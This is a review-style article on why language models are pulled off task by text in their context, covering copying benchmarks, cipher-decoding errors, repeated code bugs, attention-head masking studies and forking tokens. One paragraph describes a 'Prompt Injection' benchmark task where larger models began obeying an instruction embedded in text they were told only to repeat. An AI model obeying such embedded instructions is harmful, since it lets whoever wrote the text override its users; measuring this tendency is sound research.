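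| Pattern Match Suppression | With a solved item | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |

With the original prompts, accuracy on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap fell and then rose again as models got larger, but the largest model still did worse than the smallest. Wei and colleagues speculate that small models score near chance because they can do neither the real task nor an easier competing one, such as completing a famous quotation. They suggest that medium-sized models can do the easier task, which gives the wrong answer, and that only large models can ignore it and do the real task.

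This fits Memo Trap better than Resisting Correction, where the smallest model was already right 92.6% of the time. A model that knows little English but copies the nearest matching text would do well there. Its accuracy could then drop as it learns which words usually follow others.

The solved item probably helps by clarifying the instruction. The ordinary examples in Resisting Correction contain no mistakes, so they fit both copying and writing the most likely sentence. In a solved item, the copy keeps an altered word, so the task can't be to write the most likely sentence.

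*Prompt Injection*, another winning task, asks the model to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions inside them. The last sentence is itself an instruction. Performance improved with scale at first and then worsened, apparently because more capable models began to follow the inserted instruction. However, the test measured only the probability of the correct copy, so it did not show how often models would have carried out the instruction.

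Gema and colleagues reran nine of the tasks on three reasoning models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and varied how much the models reasoned before answering. All three did better on Resisting Correction with more reasoning. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. On Redefine, Claude improved and the other two changed little. Reasoning helped with exact copying but did not reliably overcome every strong prior. Newer models may well give different results.

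### Otters and others

A strong prior can also cause errors in tasks that don't involve quotations or typos. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with one correct output and varied how probable that output was as English text. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of high-probability sentences correctly and only 13% of low-probability ones. When restoring a reversed list of words to its original order, GPT-4 was correct for 97% of probable sentences and 53% of improbable ones.

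In a more direct test, the researchers changed one word in each probable sentence to a similar but unlikely word. Both models restored the likely word more often than they decoded the actual one. GPT-4 turned a plan to collaborate with "otters" into a plan to collaborate with "others", and "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own". None of these sentences contained a typo, so the models were replacing correct but unusual words.

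Bayes' rule gives a way to think about these errors. For two candidate outputs $a$ and $b$ and an encoded input $x$,

$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)} \cdot \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures how much better the encoded text fits $a$ than $b$. The second is the odds before decoding, which depend on how common the two outputs are. A perfect decoder would rule out "own", since rot-13 turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". But suppose a model decodes less reliably, so that the letters favour "owl" by only 1,000 to 1. If English favours "own" by 100,000 to 1 in that sentence, the model's answer will favour "own" by 100 to 1. This comparison is useful even if the model doesn't calculate anything this way.

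The less reliably a model can do the task, the more its output should depend on familiar text. GPT-4's errors on shift ciphers fit this prediction. On rot-13, which shifts each letter 13 places, its outputs differed from the right answer by an average of 3.4 single-character edits. With a shift of 10 places, which is much rarer in training data, the average was 68.4, and some outputs were famous lines. For a sentence about a doctor of humanities, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

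Other errors came from the prompt. A sentence about a decision influenced by the political climate came out as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so a preference for common words can't explain the change. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding, so this is a case of semantic leakage from the instructions.

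*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates a prior more cleanly by giving Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asking which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. The strings encode no message, so if a model keeps favouring certain shifts, that preference can't come from the strings.

Training a model to reason reduced the dependence on probable outputs but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also generated more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, so some extra difficulty remained even where it got the answer right. But it did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, except when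 the researchers made the items harder.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also found that models did better on shift ciphers with English words than with nonsense words. The difference was smaller for the first letter than for the whole sequence, which makes sense if earlier letters help to predict later ones, as they do in a real word. GPT-4o was the exception at a shift of 3, where its accuracy on English words stayed the same from the first letter to the third. It may have memorised English words in that well-known cipher. If so, memorisation explains some of the advantage of probable outputs.

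### Errors that lead to more errors

Sometimes the user wants the model to correct a mistake. A programmer who asks a model to finish a file, for example, doesn't want it to repeat the file's bugs. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether models repeat such bugs. They took 100,000 Python functions from public repositories, gave CodeGen models the code up to the start of each function, and sampled ten completions per function. An automatic checker looked for errors in the original code and for new ones in the completion.

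The table shows the results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The third column is calculated from the second and fourth.

| Type of error | Rate in completions when the context has the same error | Rate when it does not | Ratio | Share of completion errors with the same error in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 26.3% | 3.4% | 7.8 | 26.0% |
| Unused variable | 14.1% | 1.7% | 8.5 | 8.6% |
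| Formatted string with no value to insert | 20.6% | 0.10% | 215.5 | 35.1% |
| Unused name redefined | 2.4% | 0.12% | 21.2 | 22.3% |
| Local variable used before assignment | 7.0% | 0.06% | 108.7 | 1.1% |

Each type of error was about 8 to 216 times as common when the context already contained an error of that type. The largest ratio is for an error that rarely occurs otherwise and is harmless when the program runs. Despite these ratios, most errors of every type occurred when the context contained no error of that type, as the last column shows.

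Ding and colleagues suggest that the models learn errors from the context the same way they learn from examples. The ratios alone can't establish this, because files with errors differ from other files in many ways. Suppose that 5% of files are careless work, and that in these files the context and the completion each have an error 20% of the time, independently of each other. In all other files, both rates are 0.1%. Completions will then have an error about 18% of the time after a context with an error and 0.9% of the time after one without, a ratio of 20, even though the errors in the context have no effect on the completions.

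In this example, the model's evidence that the file is careless must still come from the context, since it has no other information about the author. But that evidence could be the naming or the layout, in which case correcting the error would have no effect. Undefined-name errors may also occur because a function is defined in another file, and the checker flags every use of it in this one, even in a good completion.

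A paired design, in which a researcher corrects or inserts a single error, would show how much of the link is causal. Kocur's experiment with Polish newspapers came close to this design for spelling. Adding passages in the old spelling made two models use it far more often. This shows that nearby text can cause a model to write forms that would be errors in modern Polish, but it doesn't show how much of the ratio of 8 or 200 in code is causal. The CodeGen models also date from 2022, so their results may not hold for current coding assistants.

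In a controlled experiment from 2025, Gema and colleagues found a related effect. They asked models to predict students' grades after seeing examples from either the same group of students or a different one. Within each group, students who studied more had lower grades, but the groups also differed from each other. The typical prediction error was 0.2 to 0.25 with examples from the same group and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from another. These errors stayed about the same whether the models reasoned for 100 tokens or 20,000. The choice of examples caused the errors, but the examples themselves were accurate. The experiment therefore shows that models extend a misleading pattern, which is not quite the same as repeating a mistake.

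### A passage that appears twice

Copying is much easier when the familiar text and the nearby text agree. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared GPT-2 with 100 people on five passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row. The participants read one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and occasionally had to guess the next word from the previous ten. They knew that the text would repeat, but not where.

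GPT-2 and the participants tended to predict the same words well or badly on the first reading of one passage, with a correlation of 0.87 between their accuracies. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second reading and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each reading, whereas GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing the passage once.

This difference arises because people forget the exact words of a passage within seconds, while a model has attention heads, called *induction heads*, that can copy the next word from an earlier occurrence of the passage anywhere in the context window. If this gives each word in a repeated 65-word passage a probability of 0.99, the chance of reproducing the whole passage by sampling is about 52%, even if nobody had written the passage before it appeared in the prompt.

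To test this account, Vaidya and colleagues changed the attention in one middle layer of GPT-2 so that it favoured recent words and gradually declined for earlier ones, as human memory does. They fitted the change to people's guesses on one passage and tested it on the others. The model's accuracy on later presentations moved closer to people's, while its predictions for the first presentation stayed largely the same. The model's advantage therefore seems to come from its attention to distant text. The experiment used only a small, older model and didn't include an instruction that conflicted with the repeated text.

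### The last 96 tokens

Nearby text can outweigh an instruction at the start of the prompt, even though a model can copy a word from hundreds of tokens back. One reason may be that the model rarely needs the distant text to predict the next token. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much of a document a model needs for this. They started with the last 32 tokens and added earlier ones until the model's top choice was the correct token and led the runner-up by at least 0.2 in probability. In long documents such as government reports and book chapters, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

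This share leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text. It also covers only the model's top choice, and models often needed more context when the whole probability distribution had to be close to the one from the full text. Even so, a model can evidently get most of its training predictions right without using text from far back. Vakilian and colleagues argue that training on such text biases models towards words that fit the last few lines.

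They tested the argument by comparing a model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last 32 tokens. Where the two differed enough, they boosted the tokens that the full text had made more likely. This raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, on questions about long texts. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 9.6 points across all 11 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that the models had given too little weight to distant text. But in several combinations the best of five sampled answers got slightly worse, so part of the gain may come from sampling fewer bad answers.

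The same bias could explain why a model switches to British spelling halfway through a long summary of a British report, despite a request for American spelling. By then the instruction may be thousands of tokens back, while the last 96 tokens are full of British forms, some of which the model wrote itself. The study didn't test this, since its questions had no competing instruction. One could test it by moving the same instruction closer to or further from the point of prediction and measuring how the log-odds between the two spellings change.

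Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts in *Resisting Correction* are only a few lines long and larger models still did worse on them. In another contest task, *Repetitive Algebra*, most of the worked examples have the same answer as the final question, but the last example has a different answer. Wei and colleagues found that the largest PaLM model was right 90.6% of the time and the smallest only 22.0%. The smallest seemed to be copying the nearest answer.

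## Which attention heads carry the effect, and does masking them help?

Only attention heads carry information between positions, so researchers have looked for the heads that contribute to copying and distraction. They test these heads by *masking* them, which means setting a head's output to zero or restricting which positions it can attend to. If masking a few chosen heads removes an effect and masking the same number of random heads doesn't, the chosen heads probably help cause it.

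Where a head attends does not show how much it affects the model's predictions. Four heads in the small version of GPT-2 consistently attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend to a different noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". They then compared continuations that suit one noun or the other, such as "blooming" and "made". On their scale, 1 matches the model's predictions for a sentence about the flower alone, and 0 matches those for a sentence about the bed alone. The average over 46 such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly favoured words that suited the subject. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, so the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second measure, based on the whole vocabulary, narrowly favoured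 the specialised heads.

### Induction heads need a cue

The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes how two heads do this together in a small two-layer model. Take the string "Category 40 ids node struction", repeated up to "node":

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "struction" then holds a record that "node" came just before.
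2. When "node" appears again, a head in the second layer matches it against these records, attends to "struction" and raises its logit. This is the induction head.

The weights of large models are much harder to analyse, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences. The usual test feeds a model a random sequence twice and checks which heads attend to the token that should come next. With this test, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

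Other components contribute to copying alongside these heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) switched off the strongest induction head in small open models, which significantly reduced copying in three of them but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feedforward network in the same layer had an equal or larger effect.

Induction can't explain why a random word such as "Promotion", placed before the question about mangoes, becomes more likely as the next token. That prompt ends in "They are", and the earlier "are" was followed by "mangoes", so an induction head would make "mangoes" more likely instead.

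In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tested ten copying heads in each of five models on prompts of the form "A B … A" and "C B … A". The second form removes the cue for copying B, which is the earlier A before it. Without that cue, the heads kept only 7% to 26% of their direct contribution to B's logit, and a separate group of induction heads kept between −1% and 4%. The same head can copy both with the cue ("induction") and without it ("entrainment"), so the two terms describe behaviours and not necessarily separate sets of heads.

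In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts rather than exact tokens and contribute to tasks such as translating single words. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly. A mask that stops a model from repeating a word might therefore still let the word's meaning influence the output. The masking experiments below measure repeated words and wrong answers but not semantic leakage.

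### A learned switch for every head

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. Testing them one at a time would miss heads that matter only in combination, and there are far too many combinations to try. Niu and colleagues instead gave each head a gate and let an optimiser find a good set to switch off. With gates, a layer's heads add this sum to the residual stream:

$$\sum_j m_j\, h_j(x)$$

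where $h_j(x)$ is the output of head $j$ and $m_j$ is 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, makes small adjustments and needs to know how each one would change the result. An on/off switch doesn't allow this, since a small adjustment either changes nothing or flips it. Each gate therefore has an adjustable number $l_j$ behind it, which goes through a smooth function before the gate is set:

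$$s_j = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_j + g_j}{\tau}\right), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_j > \tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The term $g_j$ is random noise, which makes the search try different combinations. When the model runs, each gate is fully on or fully off, but the optimiser computes its updates as if the gate had the smooth value $s_j$.

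The search minimises a loss with two parts. In words and simplified notation, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = (z_{\text{distractor}} - z_{\text{right}}) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_j p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that head $j$ is off and $|H|$ is the number of heads. The first part falls as the right answer's lead over the distractor grows, and the second penalises switching off many heads. With the study's setting of $\lambda = 1$, switching off one more head adds only about 0.001 to the loss. A head can therefore end up in the set even if removing it barely helps, which makes the exact number of heads less meaningful. Niu and colleagues ran the search on 80% of the prompts for each relation, used 10% to choose the best result and tested it on the remaining 10%.

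### The capital-city heads

For questions about capital cities, the search found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows the average results on the test prompts:

| | Original model, question alone | Original model, with added fact | 36 heads off, question alone | 36 heads off, with added fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
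| Distractor's average rank | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

In the original model, the added fact raised the distractor's logit by 4.24. With the 36 heads masked, the increase was only 0.14, although the distractor's rank still improved somewhat. The added fact also raised the right answer's logit, by 1.17 before masking and 1.72 after. A fact about another capital can thus still help as an example when its answer is no longer a strong competitor. The test prompts weren't used in the search for these heads, but the relation covers few countries.

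The 36 heads, or whatever depends on them, seem to affect words associated with the prompt as well as words repeated from it. In one example, Niu and colleagues gave the model the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The model's top choice was "Abu", the start of "Abuja", but "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth. "Berlin" was not in the prompt, so the model must have supplied it from what it had learnt about Germany. Masking the heads moved "Berlin" to 53rd place and "Moscow" to 68th, and raised the odds of "Abu" against "Berlin" from about 2.4 to 1 to about 1,900 to 1.

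Masking the heads had uneven side effects. The model could still learn from examples. With five worked examples in the prompt, its top choice was correct for 87.4% of spelling corrections before masking and 86.2% after, and for 85.4% of translations before and 84.8% after. Its accuracy on two-digit addition rose slightly. Factual recall changed more. When Niu and colleagues asked for a landmark's continent, the right answer was among the ten most probable tokens in 97% of prompts before masking and 83% after. Top-choice accuracy fell from 72% to 54.5% for a landmark's country but rose from 37% to 60.3% for a country's language.

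Niu and colleagues describe these effects as small to negligible. They warn that top-choice accuracy is unstable because some questions have several good answers (an apple can be green as well as red). That instability doesn't easily explain a 14-point drop in a top-ten score. They also report top-three scores, but in the masked model these are identical to the top-ten scores for all 15 relations, which suggests an error in the table.

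### Does each kind of fact have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues repeated the search for 14 other relations and found sets of 30 to 110 heads. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to particular relations rather than general to the model. The table shows, for six relations, how far the right answer's logit exceeded the distractor's. The figures for prompts without an added fact come from averages over all prompts, and the others come from the test prompts.

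| Relation | Heads found | Lead without added fact | Lead with added fact | With fact, relation's own heads off | With fact, capital-city heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 36 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Largest city | 33 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Country's language | 30 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Landmark's continent | 52 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 56 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
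| Product's maker | 110 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 16.5 | 7.4 |

Masking a relation's own heads did more than undo the distraction. For the inside colour of a fruit, the added fact cut the right answer's lead from 2.4 to 1.0, and masking raised it to 11.2. The loss keeps falling without limit as the lead grows, so the search continues after the distraction is gone. The search can then select heads that normally support reasonable alternatives, such as "white" for the inside of a fruit.

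The last column shows that masking the capital-city heads also helps with other relations, though not always as much as masking each relation's own heads. It worked almost as well for languages, continents and largest cities, which are often capitals, but helped much less for fruit and products.

The search also finds different heads from run to run. When Niu and colleagues repeated the capital-city search five times, they found 60 to 96 heads instead of 36. Any two runs had 32% to 55% of their combined heads in common, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance. They suggest that alternative heads can take over when others are off, so more than one set may work. But if two searches for the same relation can differ in half of their heads, finding different sets for different relations doesn't prove that the relations use different heads. Proof would require showing that the sets overlap less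 between relations than between repeated runs.

To find common heads, Liu and Chu trained a mask for each of 16 relations in each of their six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then kept the heads that at least 8 of a model's 16 masks switched off. These *shared heads* make up 2% to 4% of a model's heads. Requiring at least eight masks to switch off a head should also remove some heads that a single search picked up by accident.

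Their loss differs from Niu and colleagues' in two ways that should limit unwanted changes. It gives little further reward once the model prefers its own natural answer over the sentence in the context. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions when it is given only the question.

The next table gives the average results for the six models, with entrainment measured as the rise in log-probability per token.

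| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without added fact (%) | Accuracy with added fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Those found for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

Masking the shared heads reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, so a repeated sentence made each of its tokens about 3 times as likely instead of 7.5 times. This reduction is nearly half as large as the one from the relation-specific masks, so the two studies are compatible if entrainment depends on both shared heads and heads that vary by relation. Zheng and Shi likewise divide the heads into shared and relation-sensitive components.

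### Less copying, slightly better answers

The added fact lowered the unmasked models' accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Masking the shared heads recovered 3.8 of these points, less than a quarter, even though it nearly halved entrainment. Accuracy improved in five of the six models. The instruction-tuned versions did best. Tuned Gemma rose from 75.6% to 81.0% and tuned Llama from 77.7% to 82.2%, both within a few points of their accuracy without the added fact.

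Masking the shared heads lowered accuracy on plain questions mainly in the base models. The Gemma base model lost 8.7 points, compared with 4.6 points when random heads were masked. Anyone who masked these heads permanently would need to know how often prompts contain distracting text, because masking can worsen answers to prompts without it.

The relation-specific masks removed almost all the entrainment but recovered only 1.4 points. They did more damage to the models' answers in general, lowering accuracy on plain questions from 77.5% to 70.7%. With these masks, the added fact still reduced accuracy by an average of 8.6 points. More than half of that average comes from the Gemma base model, which scored 39.9% without the fact and 9.5% with it, perhaps because it didn't treat the text as a question to answer.

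Copying also doesn't explain why irrelevant text lowers the right answer's own logit. For example, adding "Computers are useful." to a question about Germany's capital lowered the logit for "Berlin".

### Where the right answer loses support

Kukreja and colleagues first found evidence against two simple explanations in the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. One is that the irrelevant sentence disrupts what the model retrieves about Germany, but the feedforward networks added associated information at the position of the query's subject much as they did without the sentence. The other is that the sentence attracts the heads that locate an answer in the context, but these heads gave an unrelated phrase a total attention weight of about 0.01, compared with 0.19 to 0.27 for a phrase that contained the right answer.

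The researchers then scored every head on how much it attended to the irrelevant text and how much of its support for the right answer it lost:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; D_{h,\text{alone}}^{(i)} - D_{h,\text{with}}^{(i)}\right)$$

For prompt $i$, $a_h^{(i)}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the added text. $D_h^{(i)}$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured once with the question alone and once with the added text. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the added text and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its score for that prompt is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.12. A head scores zero if it puts no attention on the added text or if its contribution grows.

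The highest-scoring heads are called *intrusion heads*. They lose support for the right answer by definition on the prompts used to select them, so the researchers examined them on other prompts. There they split each head's output into the part read from the added text and the part read from everywhere else, mainly the question. The table shows how the combined direct contributions of 20 such heads changed when a short irrelevant statement was in the prompt:

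| Model | Right answer, total change | Part read from added text | Distractor, total change | Part read from added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The part of the heads' output that comes from the added text promotes added words such as "Computers" but hardly lowers the right answer, "Berlin". The right answer loses support because the heads' output includes less from the question.

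One reason could be that a head's attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on the added text is taken from other tokens. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, some of it came from the words that state what the question asks for. In Llama, most of it came from a marker at the start of the text, and the weight on the words stating the request hardly changed, so competition for attention isn't the whole explanation.

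The size of the effect differs greatly between models. In Llama, this kind of prompt lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, so the 20 heads' combined direct loss of 0.06 accounts for only about 4% of that. This set leaves out the heads most involved in using helpful text, and the heads in it may also act through later components. In another test, Kukreja and colleagues dropped that exclusion and replaced the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads at the last position with those from a run on the question alone. This recovered 24% of the lost logit in Llama, 18% in Mistral, 58% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-2 XL, while random heads recovered less than 5%. In Qwen, the short statements raised the right answer's logit on average, so there was no loss to recover.

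### Blocking the added text in ten heads

Setting an intrusion head to zero would also remove its useful contribution from the question. Kukreja and colleagues instead block the head's attention from the last position to the added text. The softmax that sets the attention weights then distributes the blocked share among the remaining positions. If $U_h$ is the part of the head's output that comes from those positions, the output becomes

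$$o_h^{\text{masked}} = \frac{U_h}{1-a_h}$$

as long as the head's inputs stay the same. With a quarter of its attention on the added text, the head loses that part of its output and contributes a third more from everything else.

For the practical test, they chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that also help the model use relevant evidence. They selected the heads on simple factual questions and applied the same mask to four harder tasks. Two of these use arithmetic problems with irrelevant additions, HotpotQA adds unneeded Wikipedia paragraphs to questions, and PubMedQA adds irrelevant abstracts to biomedical ones. *Recovery* is the share of the lost accuracy that an intervention restores:

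$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{edited} - \text{distracted}}{\text{clean} - \text{distracted}}$$

| Task | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked | Last position's state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

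Masking 20 heads recovered less than masking 10, because the larger set includes heads that the model needs for useful text. Choosing heads that attend to harmful text but not to useful text matters more than the number of heads masked.

The results behind these averages vary widely. With eight unneeded paragraphs, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 18%, and the ten-head mask raised it to 47%. With four paragraphs, it fell to 44% and the mask made no difference, while Qwen's accuracy dropped from 50% to 46% with the mask. The GSM-IC average covers only two models, with recoveries of 46% and 71%. For PubMedQA, the paper's more detailed results give a recovery of 45.3%, not 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. The comparison also doesn't include masking ten random heads, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on choosing these particular ones.

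It is also unclear why masking helps so much on the harder tasks. On the simple factual prompts, masking ten heads in Llama raised the right answer's logit by only 0.009 after a short irrelevant statement and 0.015 after a long passage. In the instruction-tuned version, masking slightly lowered the logit after a long passage. Small effects could add up over a long answer, since the mask applies to every token the model generates. The heads may also matter more in the harder tasks because the distracting text there resembles the useful text. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

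The 97.6% recovery in the last column is useful as a diagnostic but not as a remedy. At each step, the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the last position with its state from a run without the distracting text. Anyone who can do that run could simply use its answer. They also made the replacement very late, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama. By then the model has done most of its computation for the next token, so it's unsurprising that the clean state restores the clean answer. The result confirms that the damage is present in the last position's state near the end of the computation, but not that intrusion heads caused it.

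### Two sets of heads that barely overlap

Entrainment heads and intrusion heads both promote words from the added text, but in Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads is among Niu and colleagues' 36 capital-city entrainment heads. The two sets are therefore not the same, but this doesn't show that they overlap less than chance would predict. Two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time. The sets differ more clearly in their position in the model, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

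Intrusion heads seem to read the added text directly, rather than react to irrelevant words that copying heads have already brought to the last position. When Kukreja and colleagues removed the copying heads' influence on the intrusion heads' queries, the right answer's log-probability changed by at most 0.005. However, they used their own selection of copying heads, not the entrainment set.

The different selection methods may explain much of the disagreement. Niu and colleagues searched for heads whose removal widens the right answer's lead over one distractor, mostly using facts of the same kind as the question. The intrusion score measures how much support the right answer loses after irrelevant text, regardless of which word gains. Neither set of heads should be taken as a full account of distraction. When Kukreja and colleagues restored the outputs of all attention heads in the middle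 third of the layers, they reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in the right answer's logit in four of the five models. Blocking what the same heads read from the added text raised the logit by at most 0.17. Much of the damage therefore seems to reach the answer by indirect routes, which masking a few heads that read the added text doesn't block.

### Using a mask outside the laboratory

The ten-head mask does not detect irrelevant text, so someone must mark which part of the prompt is unwanted. When a prompt contained both a helpful and an irrelevant passage, blocking 20 intrusion heads from attending to either one lowered the correct answer's probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. If the irrelevant passage is already known, an application could usually delete it. The mask would be more useful for text that must stay in the prompt but should have less influence, such as retrieved documents of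 uncertain value. The available tests do not show that it can limit the harm from such text without losing the evidence it contains.

Niu and colleagues' masks and Liu and Chu's shared-head mask switch the heads off completely, so they can be applied without locating the unwanted text, but they also remove the heads' effect on wanted text. The side-effect tests covered factual recall, arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. They did not cover quoting a document or repeating a sentence with its typos, tasks that may need heads that make a repeated word more likely.

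Each model also needs its own mask. The ten-head sets for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B share about six heads. Finding the heads requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't normally have.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Kukreja and colleagues also tried the diagnostic replacement on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy on single-token answers again reached or exceeded the clean level. They report no results for the ten-head mask at that size. They also did not test whether the strongest current models have similar heads, or whether masking them would still help a model that reasons before it answers.

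## How often does the shift change the answer?

Many shifts leave the right answer most likely, as happened on average when Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B irrelevant text. The best recent evidence on how often the answer changes comes from tests that put irrelevant text before ordinary benchmark questions. The average accuracy of strong models usually changes little, but for any given model some questions become much harder and others easier.

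### Near ties and forks

A small shift can change the next token if two candidates are nearly tied. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 solved a physics problem step by step. For the first digit of the result, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The log-odds of "9" over "8" were only 0.62, so added text that lowered them by more than that would have changed the greedy choice. The change would have helped here, because the equation the model had just written gives 8.9, the correct answer. The model wrote 9.8, perhaps because that is the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface.

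A single token can also largely determine what follows. In another question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token of its reasoning, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The model then named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and from that point nearly every continuation ended with her name. The model's apparent confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

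Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a *forking token*. To find forks, they went through one answer token by token, trying every alternative with a probability of at least 5%. They let the model finish the text 30 times from each alternative and recorded the final answers. The distribution of final answers changed abruptly at some point in 27% to 43% of the responses to maths and knowledge questions. The figure was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 7% for short stories and zero for a simple coin-flip task. Some forks occurred at tokens that carry little meaning. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

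The risk accumulates over a long answer. If $h_t$ is the probability of drawing a token at position $t$ that leads to a very different distribution of final answers, the chance of never drawing one is

$$\prod_{t}(1-h_t)$$

If the risk of a fork is 1% at each of 100 tokens, the chance of avoiding every fork is 37%. In the study, this chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

These figures come from one older model and 30 questions per task. The researchers also weighted each continuation by its probability, which lets a few likely continuations dominate the estimate and could make the answers look more changeable than they are. Because they varied the model's output rather than its prompt, the study shows how a small shift at a critical point in the output could change a whole answer, but not how often irrelevant text in the prompt has this effect.

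### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of added text by inserting one irrelevant sentence before the question in each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The inserted sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't change the correct answer of 24.

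The full dataset, GSM-IC, contains 58,052 versions of the 100 problems. The researchers ran 4,000 of them, mainly on Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, and also tried adding an instruction: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The table shows the results for Codex in per cent:

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy on original problems | With irrelevant sentence | With sentence and instruction | Problems solved in every version, without instruction |
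|---|---|---|---|---|
| An example solved step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 6.0 |
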